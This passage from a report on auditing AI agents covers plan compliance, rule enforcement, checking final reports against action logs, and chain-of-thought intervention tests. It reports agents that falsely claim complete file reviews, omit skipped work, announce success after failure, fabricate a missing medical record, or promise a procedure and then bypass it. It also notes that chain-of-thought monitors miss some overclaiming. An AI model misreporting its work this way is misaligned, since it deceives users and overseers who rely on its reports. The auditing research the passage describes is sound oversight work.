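| | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
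| | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

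Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full almost everywhere, but some of that decline is expected because each added step is another chance to deviate. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would follow 41% of four-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans in full. The figures for Mind2Web look much like this. The decline is steeper on ALFWorld, which suggests that agents there lose track of longer plans, or that longer plans go with harder tasks.

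The percentages are also rough. Two people read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them about whether the agent had kept its plan. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a kappa of 0.35, and the checker's agreement with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34). Oota and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the checker is no more erratic than a person. The low agreement also means that it is often unclear whether an agent followed a free-text plan. In the bug-fixing study, where fixed rules defined four broad phases, people and program almost always agreed. An auditor who wants that level of agreement should have the agent write its plan using the specification's own step names, with the proof required for each step defined in advance.

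### Letting software drive the plan

Oota and colleagues also built versions in which software, not the model, decides which step comes next. In the predefined version, the agent works through a fixed list. The sequential version revises the rest of the list after each step. The hierarchical one splits the task into subgoals for separate workers, and the search version carries out up to four complete plans and has a judge pick the best result. These are the shares of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed:

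| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.840 | 0.918 |
| Mind2Web | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.400 |
| WebArena | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.580 |

The main result, a rise from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, compares one attempt with the best of about three. The extra attempts explain only a little of the gain, since three runs without a plan, followed by the same judge, reached 0.526. The hierarchical version's 0.840 is a fairer figure to compare with 0.48, and it is still a large gain. On WebArena, though, enforcing a predefined or sequential plan did worse than leaving the model free to ignore its plan. The versions also divide the work among model calls differently, so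 the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping to a plan.

Enforcing the order of steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its predefined plan in 1% of tasks within the limit of 24 actions. Oota and colleagues don't run their checker on the enforced versions because the software is designed to dispatch the steps in order. An auditor can accept this design as evidence of order, but still needs a record proving that each step was completed.

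### One set of rules for checking, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez start from rules that people write, as in the account-deletion specification, rather than from the agent's plan. Unlike those formulas, their language can refer to particular values in the log. A rule can require that every account in a deletion call also appears in a backup call, so backing up one account is no longer enough to allow deleting two.

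Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

If the hold-check rule had a weight of 10 and five other rules had a weight of 1 each, a run without the hold check would score $1 - 10/15 \approx 0.33$, and a run without the confirmation would score $1 - 1/15 \approx 0.93$. Weighting the rules this way avoids treating all steps equally, but somebody has to choose the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice strongly affects the score.

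When used as an enforcer, the software adds each proposed call to the log so far and tests the rules before the call runs. It can block only violations that nothing later could repair. For example, it can enforce "No deletion before a clear hold reply", because requesting a deletion without that reply breaks the rule whatever follows. It can't judge whether the agent has broken "A confirmation follows every deletion" until the run ends, because the confirmation could still come.

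The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, using artificial arithmetic tools so that the models could not know the answers from training. In one setting, the software blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent. In a stricter setting, it also ended the run if the agent repeatedly broke the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers | Full-sequence checks passed | Compliance | With warnings | With forced stops |
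|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

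The first three columns come from runs without enforcement. Every model scored lowest on getting the whole sequence in the right order and much higher on calling the right number of tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer by the wrong procedure. Qwen3-Next-80B followed procedures fairly well, but more than half of its answers were wrong.

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. Forced stops were less helpful, since an agent that has been cut off cannot correct itself. But under the warning setting, if the agent's next call is identical to the blocked one, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. Agents rarely did this in the tests, but the gap matters for irreversible actions, since an agent that repeated its call to delete the account would succeed. For the hold check, a company would need the system's hard stop, which halts the run at the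 first violation, but Elkoussy and Perez did not test it.

The same score can be used for training, because an agent that follows part of a procedure gets part of the reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance as half the reward and the rest split between a correct answer and closeness to a reference run. On two kinds of procedure not used in training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains are large, but they come from one small model in an artificial setting, and the mixed reward makes it impossible to tell how much the compliance part contributed. A company that trains on its compliance rules should also keep some checks out of the reward, because otherwise a high score may show only that the model has learned to satisfy those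 particular rules.

### When departing from the plan is right

All these scores rely on the plan still being right when the agent acts, which it often isn't. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes broken tools and unsolvable tasks among its 4,209 test cases. *PlanBench-XL* sets 327 retail tasks over 1,665 tools, where a plausible series of calls can fail without any error message and the agent has to find another way. An agent that followed its first plan to the end in such a case would comply with the plan but fail the task.

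Liu and colleagues found that a model could fix some bugs with no plan that it failed to fix under the standard plan. In the failed runs, the model wrote a wrong reproduction test when told to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They caution that the model's memory of the benchmark could also explain this. They advise using compliance as a signal about the process and not maximising it.

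The account deletion example shows how badly a raw score can mislead. Suppose the agent plans all six steps, verifies the customer's identity, finds an active hold and stops, as the company wants it to. It has carried out two of the six planned steps, so phase and order compliance are both $1/3$ and the overall score is about 0.48, well below the 0.89 for the agent that deleted the account without checking for a hold.

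Blocking can do harm for the same reason. Elkoussy and Perez's rules stay fixed during a run, so they can't adapt when, for example, an empty search result makes the next step pointless. Stopping an agent halfway through dependent changes can also leave the system inconsistent. If the agent has removed a customer's login but not her records, ending the run there may be worse than letting it finish or handing the case to a person.

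### Recording a revision

To tell a justified change from an omission, the auditor needs a record written when the plan changed. The scaffold can provide a plan-revision tool that records in the action log the old step, the new step, the reason, and the log entry that prompted the change. The agent has to record the revision before taking the action it affects, because an explanation that appears only afterwards may be an excuse.

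The model still writes the reason itself, so the auditor should check that the cited entry exists and supports the reason. For example, if the reason is "The backup service is down", the entry should show a failed call to that service. With such entries, the auditor can sort each planned step into one of five groups.

| Status | What the log has to contain | Omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The proof named in the specification | No |
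| Not applicable | An entry showing that the step's condition was false, such as a zero balance | No |
| Replaced | An earlier revision, the entry that prompted it, and proof of the substitute step | No |
| Stopped | The obstacle, and no later action that depended on the step | No |
| Omitted | None of these | Yes |

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar allowance when judging agents' reports by not counting honest failure or disclosed limitations as deception.

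Oota and colleagues use this principle in a separate test, in which a language model grades how fully the agent carried out its plan. They instruct the judge to grade against the revised plan if the agent explicitly revised it. This is fair to an agent that adapts, but an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to match its actions can never fail. For example, their sequential version may rewrite the remaining steps after every action, and on ALFWorld it completed 100% of its planned steps with every model.

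The auditor should therefore keep every version of the plan and compare the agent's actions with the version in force at the time, to check whether the agent did what it said it would do. The auditor should also compare the actions with the specification, which the agent cannot change, to check whether the agent did what the company requires. For example, an agent may switch to a second backup service when the first one fails, but it may not decide that the account needs no backup. Only the person responsible for a rule can waive it, and the waiver needs its own entry under that person's login.

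In the run that stopped at the hold, the agent would log a revision that cites the register's reply and drops the four remaining steps. The run then scores 1 against the plan in force, and it breaks no temporal rule because the agent deleted nothing. The run without a hold check breaks the hold rule however well it matches its plan. A company should fail any run that breaks a rule like that one, and use the compliance score to choose which of the remaining runs a person reads first.

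Counting revisions across many runs is also useful. If agents keep replacing the same step for the same well-supported reason, the plan probably needs to change, as the standard bug-fixing plan did when two models kept running tests that were not in it.

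## Comparing the agent's final report with its action log

An agent that departs from its plan for a good reason still has to disclose the change, and most users learn what happened only from the final report. An auditor can check each claim in that report against the action log. When researchers did this for twelve models in September 2026, more than half of the reports were misleading about how much the agent had read.

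### Turning a report into claims

The auditor first splits the report into claims, each covering a single action, result or statement of scope. "I ran the tests and they all pass" contains two claims, because the agent may have run the tests and had some fail. For each claim, the auditor looks for the log entry listed in the specification as proof, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to check from the log.

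Words such as "all" and "fully" have to become lists before anyone can check them. In the account-deletion example, the agent wrote "all checks completed". The company requires three checks before a deletion:

| Claim | Action log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the customer's identity | Identity check, passed | Supported |
| Checked for a legal hold | No call | Contradicted |
| Checked whether money was owing | Balance query, returned zero | Supported |

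The auditor then works in the other direction, from the specification and the log back to the report, to find gaps that the report leaves out. An agent that skipped the hold check could report the gap in three ways:

- **Admission:** "I did not check the hold register."
- **Omission:** "I verified her identity, took a backup and deleted the account." Every word is true, but the customer's file now looks complete.
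- **Explicit overclaim:** "I checked the hold register and found nothing."

"All checks completed" is an overclaim if "all" means the checks the company requires, and an omission if it means the checks in the agent's own plan. Either way, it misleads a manager who has seen only the report.

The verdict depends only on whether the report matches the log, so it doesn't require a judgement about intent. The agent may have forgotten the check, lost track of a long session, or learned in training that confident reports get better ratings. The outcome doesn't affect the verdict either. If the agent never checked the register, its claim to have done so is false whether or not the account had a hold.

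### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* applies this comparison to file reviews. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent receives a folder of files and must write a short brief that includes an account of how it scoped its review. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which lines a reader must see to find each one.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
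|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and even the largest collection filled only 76% of the proprietary models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

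A program counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the final report from each of these runs, using a list of the touched and untouched files. It classed 52.8% of the reports as explicit overclaims, 27.5% as omissions and 19.6% as admissions. The researchers call the overclaims and omissions misleading, 80.4% of the reports in total.

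In one of the clearest cases, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

The first four columns of figures below are percentages of all of a model's runs. The last column gives misleading reports as a percentage of the model's incomplete reviews.

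| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7 |
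| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2 |

Models that are similarly thorough can differ in candour. GPT-5.6-sol touched every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but it admitted skipping files in only 3 of its 59 incomplete reviews, while Opus 5 did so in 25 of 61. The models also mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, so a company that counted only false statements would rank it first, but in 54 runs it didn't mention the files it had skipped. When Opus 5 skipped files, it always either admitted it or falsely claimed a complete review.

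### What the false claims concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. The paper's discussion describes this as the chance of missing at least one defect, but the figures are percentages of individual defects missed.

The false claim is unlikely to be why these agents missed defects. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot. Detection depended on whether the agent saw the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and under 2% otherwise. An overclaim does harm by removing the reader's reason to look again, whereas a manager who reads an admission knows to have somebody check the remaining files.

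### Delegating the reading

Some agents can give part of a job to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back. The researchers ran six of the models, three Claude and three GPT, another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
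| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The last row supports this, but it compares different sets of runs, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. As a share of all runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. Users are therefore better off with delegation, but an incomplete review is even less likely to come with a warning.

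When the main agent delegates work, it may also repeat a subagent's false claim in its report. The paper quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The log has to include the subagents' tool calls, or the auditor would mark a true statement such as "we read every file" as false.

### How far to trust the figures

The measure of reading is lenient, and a stricter one would find more overclaims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, but the judge could not class any of those runs as an overclaim, even if the report claimed a full reading.

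The judge's reliability is a smaller concern for the main result. When the researchers had it classify each incomplete review eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, the same ambiguity as in "all checks completed", and these don't affect the 80.4%. However, repetition tests only consistency, so the judge could still be making the same mistake each time.

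The omissions are more debatable, because selective reading can be a sensible way to review a large collection. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of 100 files, including all four with planted defects, and listed the areas it had covered without mentioning the rest. The prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so failing to mention the 25 unopened files is a poor answer, but some readers would not call it misleading. The finding that 52.8% of incomplete reviews contained an explicit false claim is firmer, because saying that a file was read when it was never opened is false even if skipping it was sensible.

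All five tasks are file reviews, and the researchers made them demanding because smaller and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to short tasks or other kinds of work. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The paper cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes.

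### Reports of success after failure

While OverclaimBench compares agents' reports with their actions, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares reports with outcomes, using 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues rescored. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database had no record of one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (35.6%) ended with a claim of success and no acknowledgement of a problem, which is about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

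The share was 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second observer may help, but the evidence comes from a single domain. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they reported a status. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and includes only agent designs that sometimes report failure.

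These false successes differ slightly from overclaims. A program assigned the τ²-bench labels based on the wording of the closing message and the failed outcome, without matching the claim to a tool call. An agent that issued a refund to the wrong card could therefore count as a false success even though the log supports its statement that it issued a refund. Human reviewers upheld 92% of the false-success labels in a sample, so such cases are probably uncommon.

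Advani also tested whether judges could spot the false successes from the full record. Shown one false success and one real one, the best judge would have found the false one more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, at 83%. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were wrong. An auditor could use such a classifier to decide which reports to check first. The auditor should then look up each claim in the log, because a judge asked only whether the agent succeeded may trust the report's tone.

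### When a tool fails or a file is missing

Agents may also fill gaps when something prevents them from doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with broken tools and missing files. Some guessed, for example by giving a specific drug dose when they couldn't find the real one. In the worst cases, an agent that couldn't download a medical record wrote one itself, saved it under the requested filename, and then analysed it as if it were the original.

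A careless comparison with the log can miss this, because the log would contain a successful read of a file with the right name. The auditor has to check where the file came from. An earlier entry showing that the agent wrote the file is enough to reject the claim.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents reported a failure honestly when the tool's response included an explicit failure message, and most fabrication occurred when they had to infer the failure themselves. Adding a sentence to the prompt to name a failure state reduced dishonest answers about tenfold and produced a flag that a program could search for. For the account deletion, the scaffold should therefore label a timed-out hold query as a failure instead of passing an empty reply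 to the agent.

### Promising to follow a procedure

An agent can also misstate its method before it starts. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, introduced BS-Bench, which tests whether agents follow instructions such as opening each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. The score compares how often a model agrees to the procedure with how often the log shows that it followed it:

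$$\text{compliance gap} = \text{verbal compliance rate} - \text{actual compliance rate}.$$

Across 60 sessions under default conditions, none of the six models followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions but bypassed the procedure every time. Compliance rose to about 75% when the tools for delegating the work were removed, although one table in the paper gives 100%. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and the work has a single author, so the zero compliance rate is weak evidence about current agents.

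A batched call that returned the contents of 50 files would count as touching all of them in OverclaimBench but as a failure in BS-Bench. Both results are right, because such a call can support the claim "I read every file" but not "I opened each file individually."

Shin also asked nine people to identify the compliant sessions from the text alone, and they recognised none of the 15. Shin argues from information theory that no observer could identify compliance from text, but this goes too far. The theorem shows that a reader can't extract more information about the agent's behaviour than the text contains, not that the text contains none. The advice to check the log is sound either way.

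### What developers report

Developers now include such behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicts about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work in ChatGPT than with GPT-5.5, based on a simulation in which the new model continued real conversations. The estimate is rough because the simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is more than the predicted change, although comparing two simulated models should cancel some of the error. The prediction is compatible with the GPT-5.6 models' poor results on OverclaimBench, because most ChatGPT conversations don't involve reviewing hundreds of files.

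OpenAI describes most misaligned behaviour in coding work, including overclaiming success, as low severity. It also found that a monitor reading only the chain of thought can miss overclaiming. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its chain of thought to disclose a broken tool, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. An action log can't reveal this fault, which is different from falsely claiming to have completed work. On completion claims, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a secondhand account of an earlier Anthropic card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If those figures are right, the improvement is large, but it did not carry over to the long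 reviews in OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its runs.

### What a log entry proves

A log entry proves that the agent made a call and got a result, but not that the call did what the report claims. OpenAI describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known answer. An auditor who checked only that the script ran successfully would have accepted the claim.

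The log also does not show that the model understood what it read. In the proof-review task, some agents opened a defective proof and certified it. In their reports, they restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The log supports the claim "I read this proof", but a reader has to compare the report with the file to see that "I checked it line by line" is doubtful.

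The log also cannot show whether the agent used a result. If the register had returned "no hold" before the deletion, the log would support the claim "I checked for a legal hold" but not "I deleted the account because there was no hold".

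## Changing steps to see whether the answer depends on them

An auditor can test whether the hold register's reply affected the account deletion by changing the reply, or a sentence of the reasoning, and running the agent again. This is an intervention test, and it addresses faithfulness, which the checks on presence, validity and execution do not settle.

### Running the test

The auditor keeps the question, the instructions and the model's settings the same, and changes one step of the chain of thought. They can delete the step, corrupt it by making it false, or paraphrase it. They then discard everything after that step and have the model continue from there. They can also truncate the chain by cutting it off and asking for the answer immediately.

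Most models choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change without any edit. The auditor therefore needs unedited repeats, in which the model continues from the same point with the original step in place. Suppose the agent deletes the account in 19 of 20 unedited repeats. If it also deletes the account in 18 of 20 runs whose reasoning says "active hold", the edit made almost no difference. If it does so in only 2, the deletion depends on that step. Small samples can't rule out rare failures, though. Even if the agent deleted the account in none of 20 edited runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

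These runs need a copy of the company's system, or the test will delete real accounts. The edit also has to be consistent with the rest of the transcript. If the reasoning is changed to "active hold" but the register's reply just above it still reads "no hold", an agent that goes ahead may be relying on the better evidence.

### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that later studies build on. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences.

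In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model used the altered figure and got 6%. That was not one of the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%.

To measure how much the model relied on its written reasoning, they cut each chain off after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. They plotted this match rate against how much of the chain was kept. The area over the curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and larger if the model needs more of the text. They calculated the same area for the test in which they added mistakes to the chain.

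| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's reliance on its chain of thought varied widely between tasks. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest science sets. Reliance was also only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic questions, the model relied heavily on its reasoning, which raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

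Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text helps for reasons other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) varies the dots test by replacing the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes.

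On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could more often reach its answer without the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, so these tests can rule out particular failures but can't confirm that the written reasoning is faithful.

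### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains and often correct themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited the chains of nine open-weight models at five points, using changes such as a false fact, random characters or the opening of an unrelated chain, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most settings, most of the continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more damage. Recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning, as models wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery is probably less reliable on harder problems.

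Paraphrasing now lowered accuracy, though it had no effect in 2023. von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of those expressions of doubt. Paraphrasing was also their only edit that rewrote the whole chain up to that point instead of one step. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore no longer good evidence of a hidden code.

Difficulty still matters. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in correct solutions and had the model continue. These are the outcomes for Gemma-2-9B, a model without special reasoning training:

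| Questions | Ignored the error silently | Corrected it in writing | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. Among runs that did not end in a wrong answer, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of silently ignored errors from 4.0% to 89.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with reasoning training, followed the errors less often.

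When Jia and Mu edited steps in multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while verbal edits, such as a confident false claim, did so in at most 24.2%. They attribute only 0.8% of the variation they could explain to the kind of edit and 98.8% to the task's difficulty, but the gap on arithmetic suggests that the kind of edit sometimes matters more than that. An auditor should try more than one kind of edit before concluding that a step has no effect.

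### Two measures of the change

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, compares the original answer $a$ with the answer after the edit, $a^*$. If $S(a, a^*)$ is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*).$$

Answers with a similarity of 0.97 give a score of 0.03, meaning that the edit had almost no effect.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. For a question $q$, the original reasoning $r$, and a version $r^{(i)}$ in which they replaced step $i$ and regenerated the rest, the score is

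$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

Suppose the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The LIFT score is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.30 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ natural-log units, which means the answer is a third as likely as before. A fall from 0.09 to 0.03 gives the same score, so an auditor should report the probabilities too. LIFT and $\phi$ can also disagree. On a question with five options, an answer with a probability of 0.30 may still be the model's first choice, in which case $\phi$ is 0 while the LIFT score is 1.10.

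Swaroop and colleagues replace each step with an irrelevant fact from a related subject, rewritten in the style of the original. They found that scores below 0.5 usually meant the model had ignored or corrected the edit. Scores above 8 usually meant the text had become incoherent, so a very high score can come from a clumsy edit.

Scores also depend heavily on the procedure, so only scores from the same procedure are comparable. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, the average score was 0.58 when the model regenerated the later steps, 0.43 when those steps stayed in place, and 3.47 when the researchers removed them. Keeping the later steps gives a low score partly because they often repeat the result.

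LIFT also trains a model to continue from the altered steps, which raised the scores of all three models tested. In one example, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance music, at a funeral. Every reasoning step scored zero before training. Afterwards the average was about 3, meaning that an irrelevant sentence made the correct answer roughly 20 times less likely. But the question already stated the facts in the reasoning, so ignoring an irrelevant sentence was sensible. The trained model relies more on its written reasoning, which also makes it easier to mislead.

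Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. However, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics was 41% after LIFT and 50% after training for accuracy alone, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Do Project Ariadne's conclusions hold?

Khanzadeh tested an agent based on GPT-4o by having a critic model contradict the first step of its reasoning. The agent continued from there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar its new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answer stayed nearly the same despite a strong contradiction.

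| Questions | Average score $\phi$ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh concludes that the agent's reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater" and that the agent decides from what the model already knows.

It is unclear how many cases support each violation rate. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the results describe 30 reasoning traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. If each trace counts once, 30 traces are too few to produce the table, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 science questions and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 general ones, for a total of at least 35.

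Even with a clear sample, the conclusion that the whole text was for show would be too strong, because the test changed only the first step. In one case, the agent had to continue from a premise denying that humans cause global warming, and its final answer was still 97% similar to the original. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often noticed such contradictions in later steps and went back to its original answer. Those later steps are also part of the reasoning and may have produced the recovery.

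Khanzadeh also reports no repeat runs without edits, so some of the mathematics score may be ordinary variation between runs. Khanzadeh claims that the answer's probability barely changed, but the similarity of two answers does not measure probability. The study provides some evidence that this agent's answers to familiar factual questions stay the same after a false first step. All the tasks were questions, so the study provides little evidence about whether a false step would change an agent's actions.

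### Edits with a known correct effect

When reasoning is written in ordinary prose, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns a structured text into a decision. In chemistry grading, for example, the model marks six to eight items as true or false, and the score is the sum of the weights of the true items. If an item worth two points is changed from true to false, the correct score falls by two. The other tasks are fact-checking with a list of yes-or-no questions, checking a statement with a query over a table, and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables.

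The researchers made two kinds of edit:

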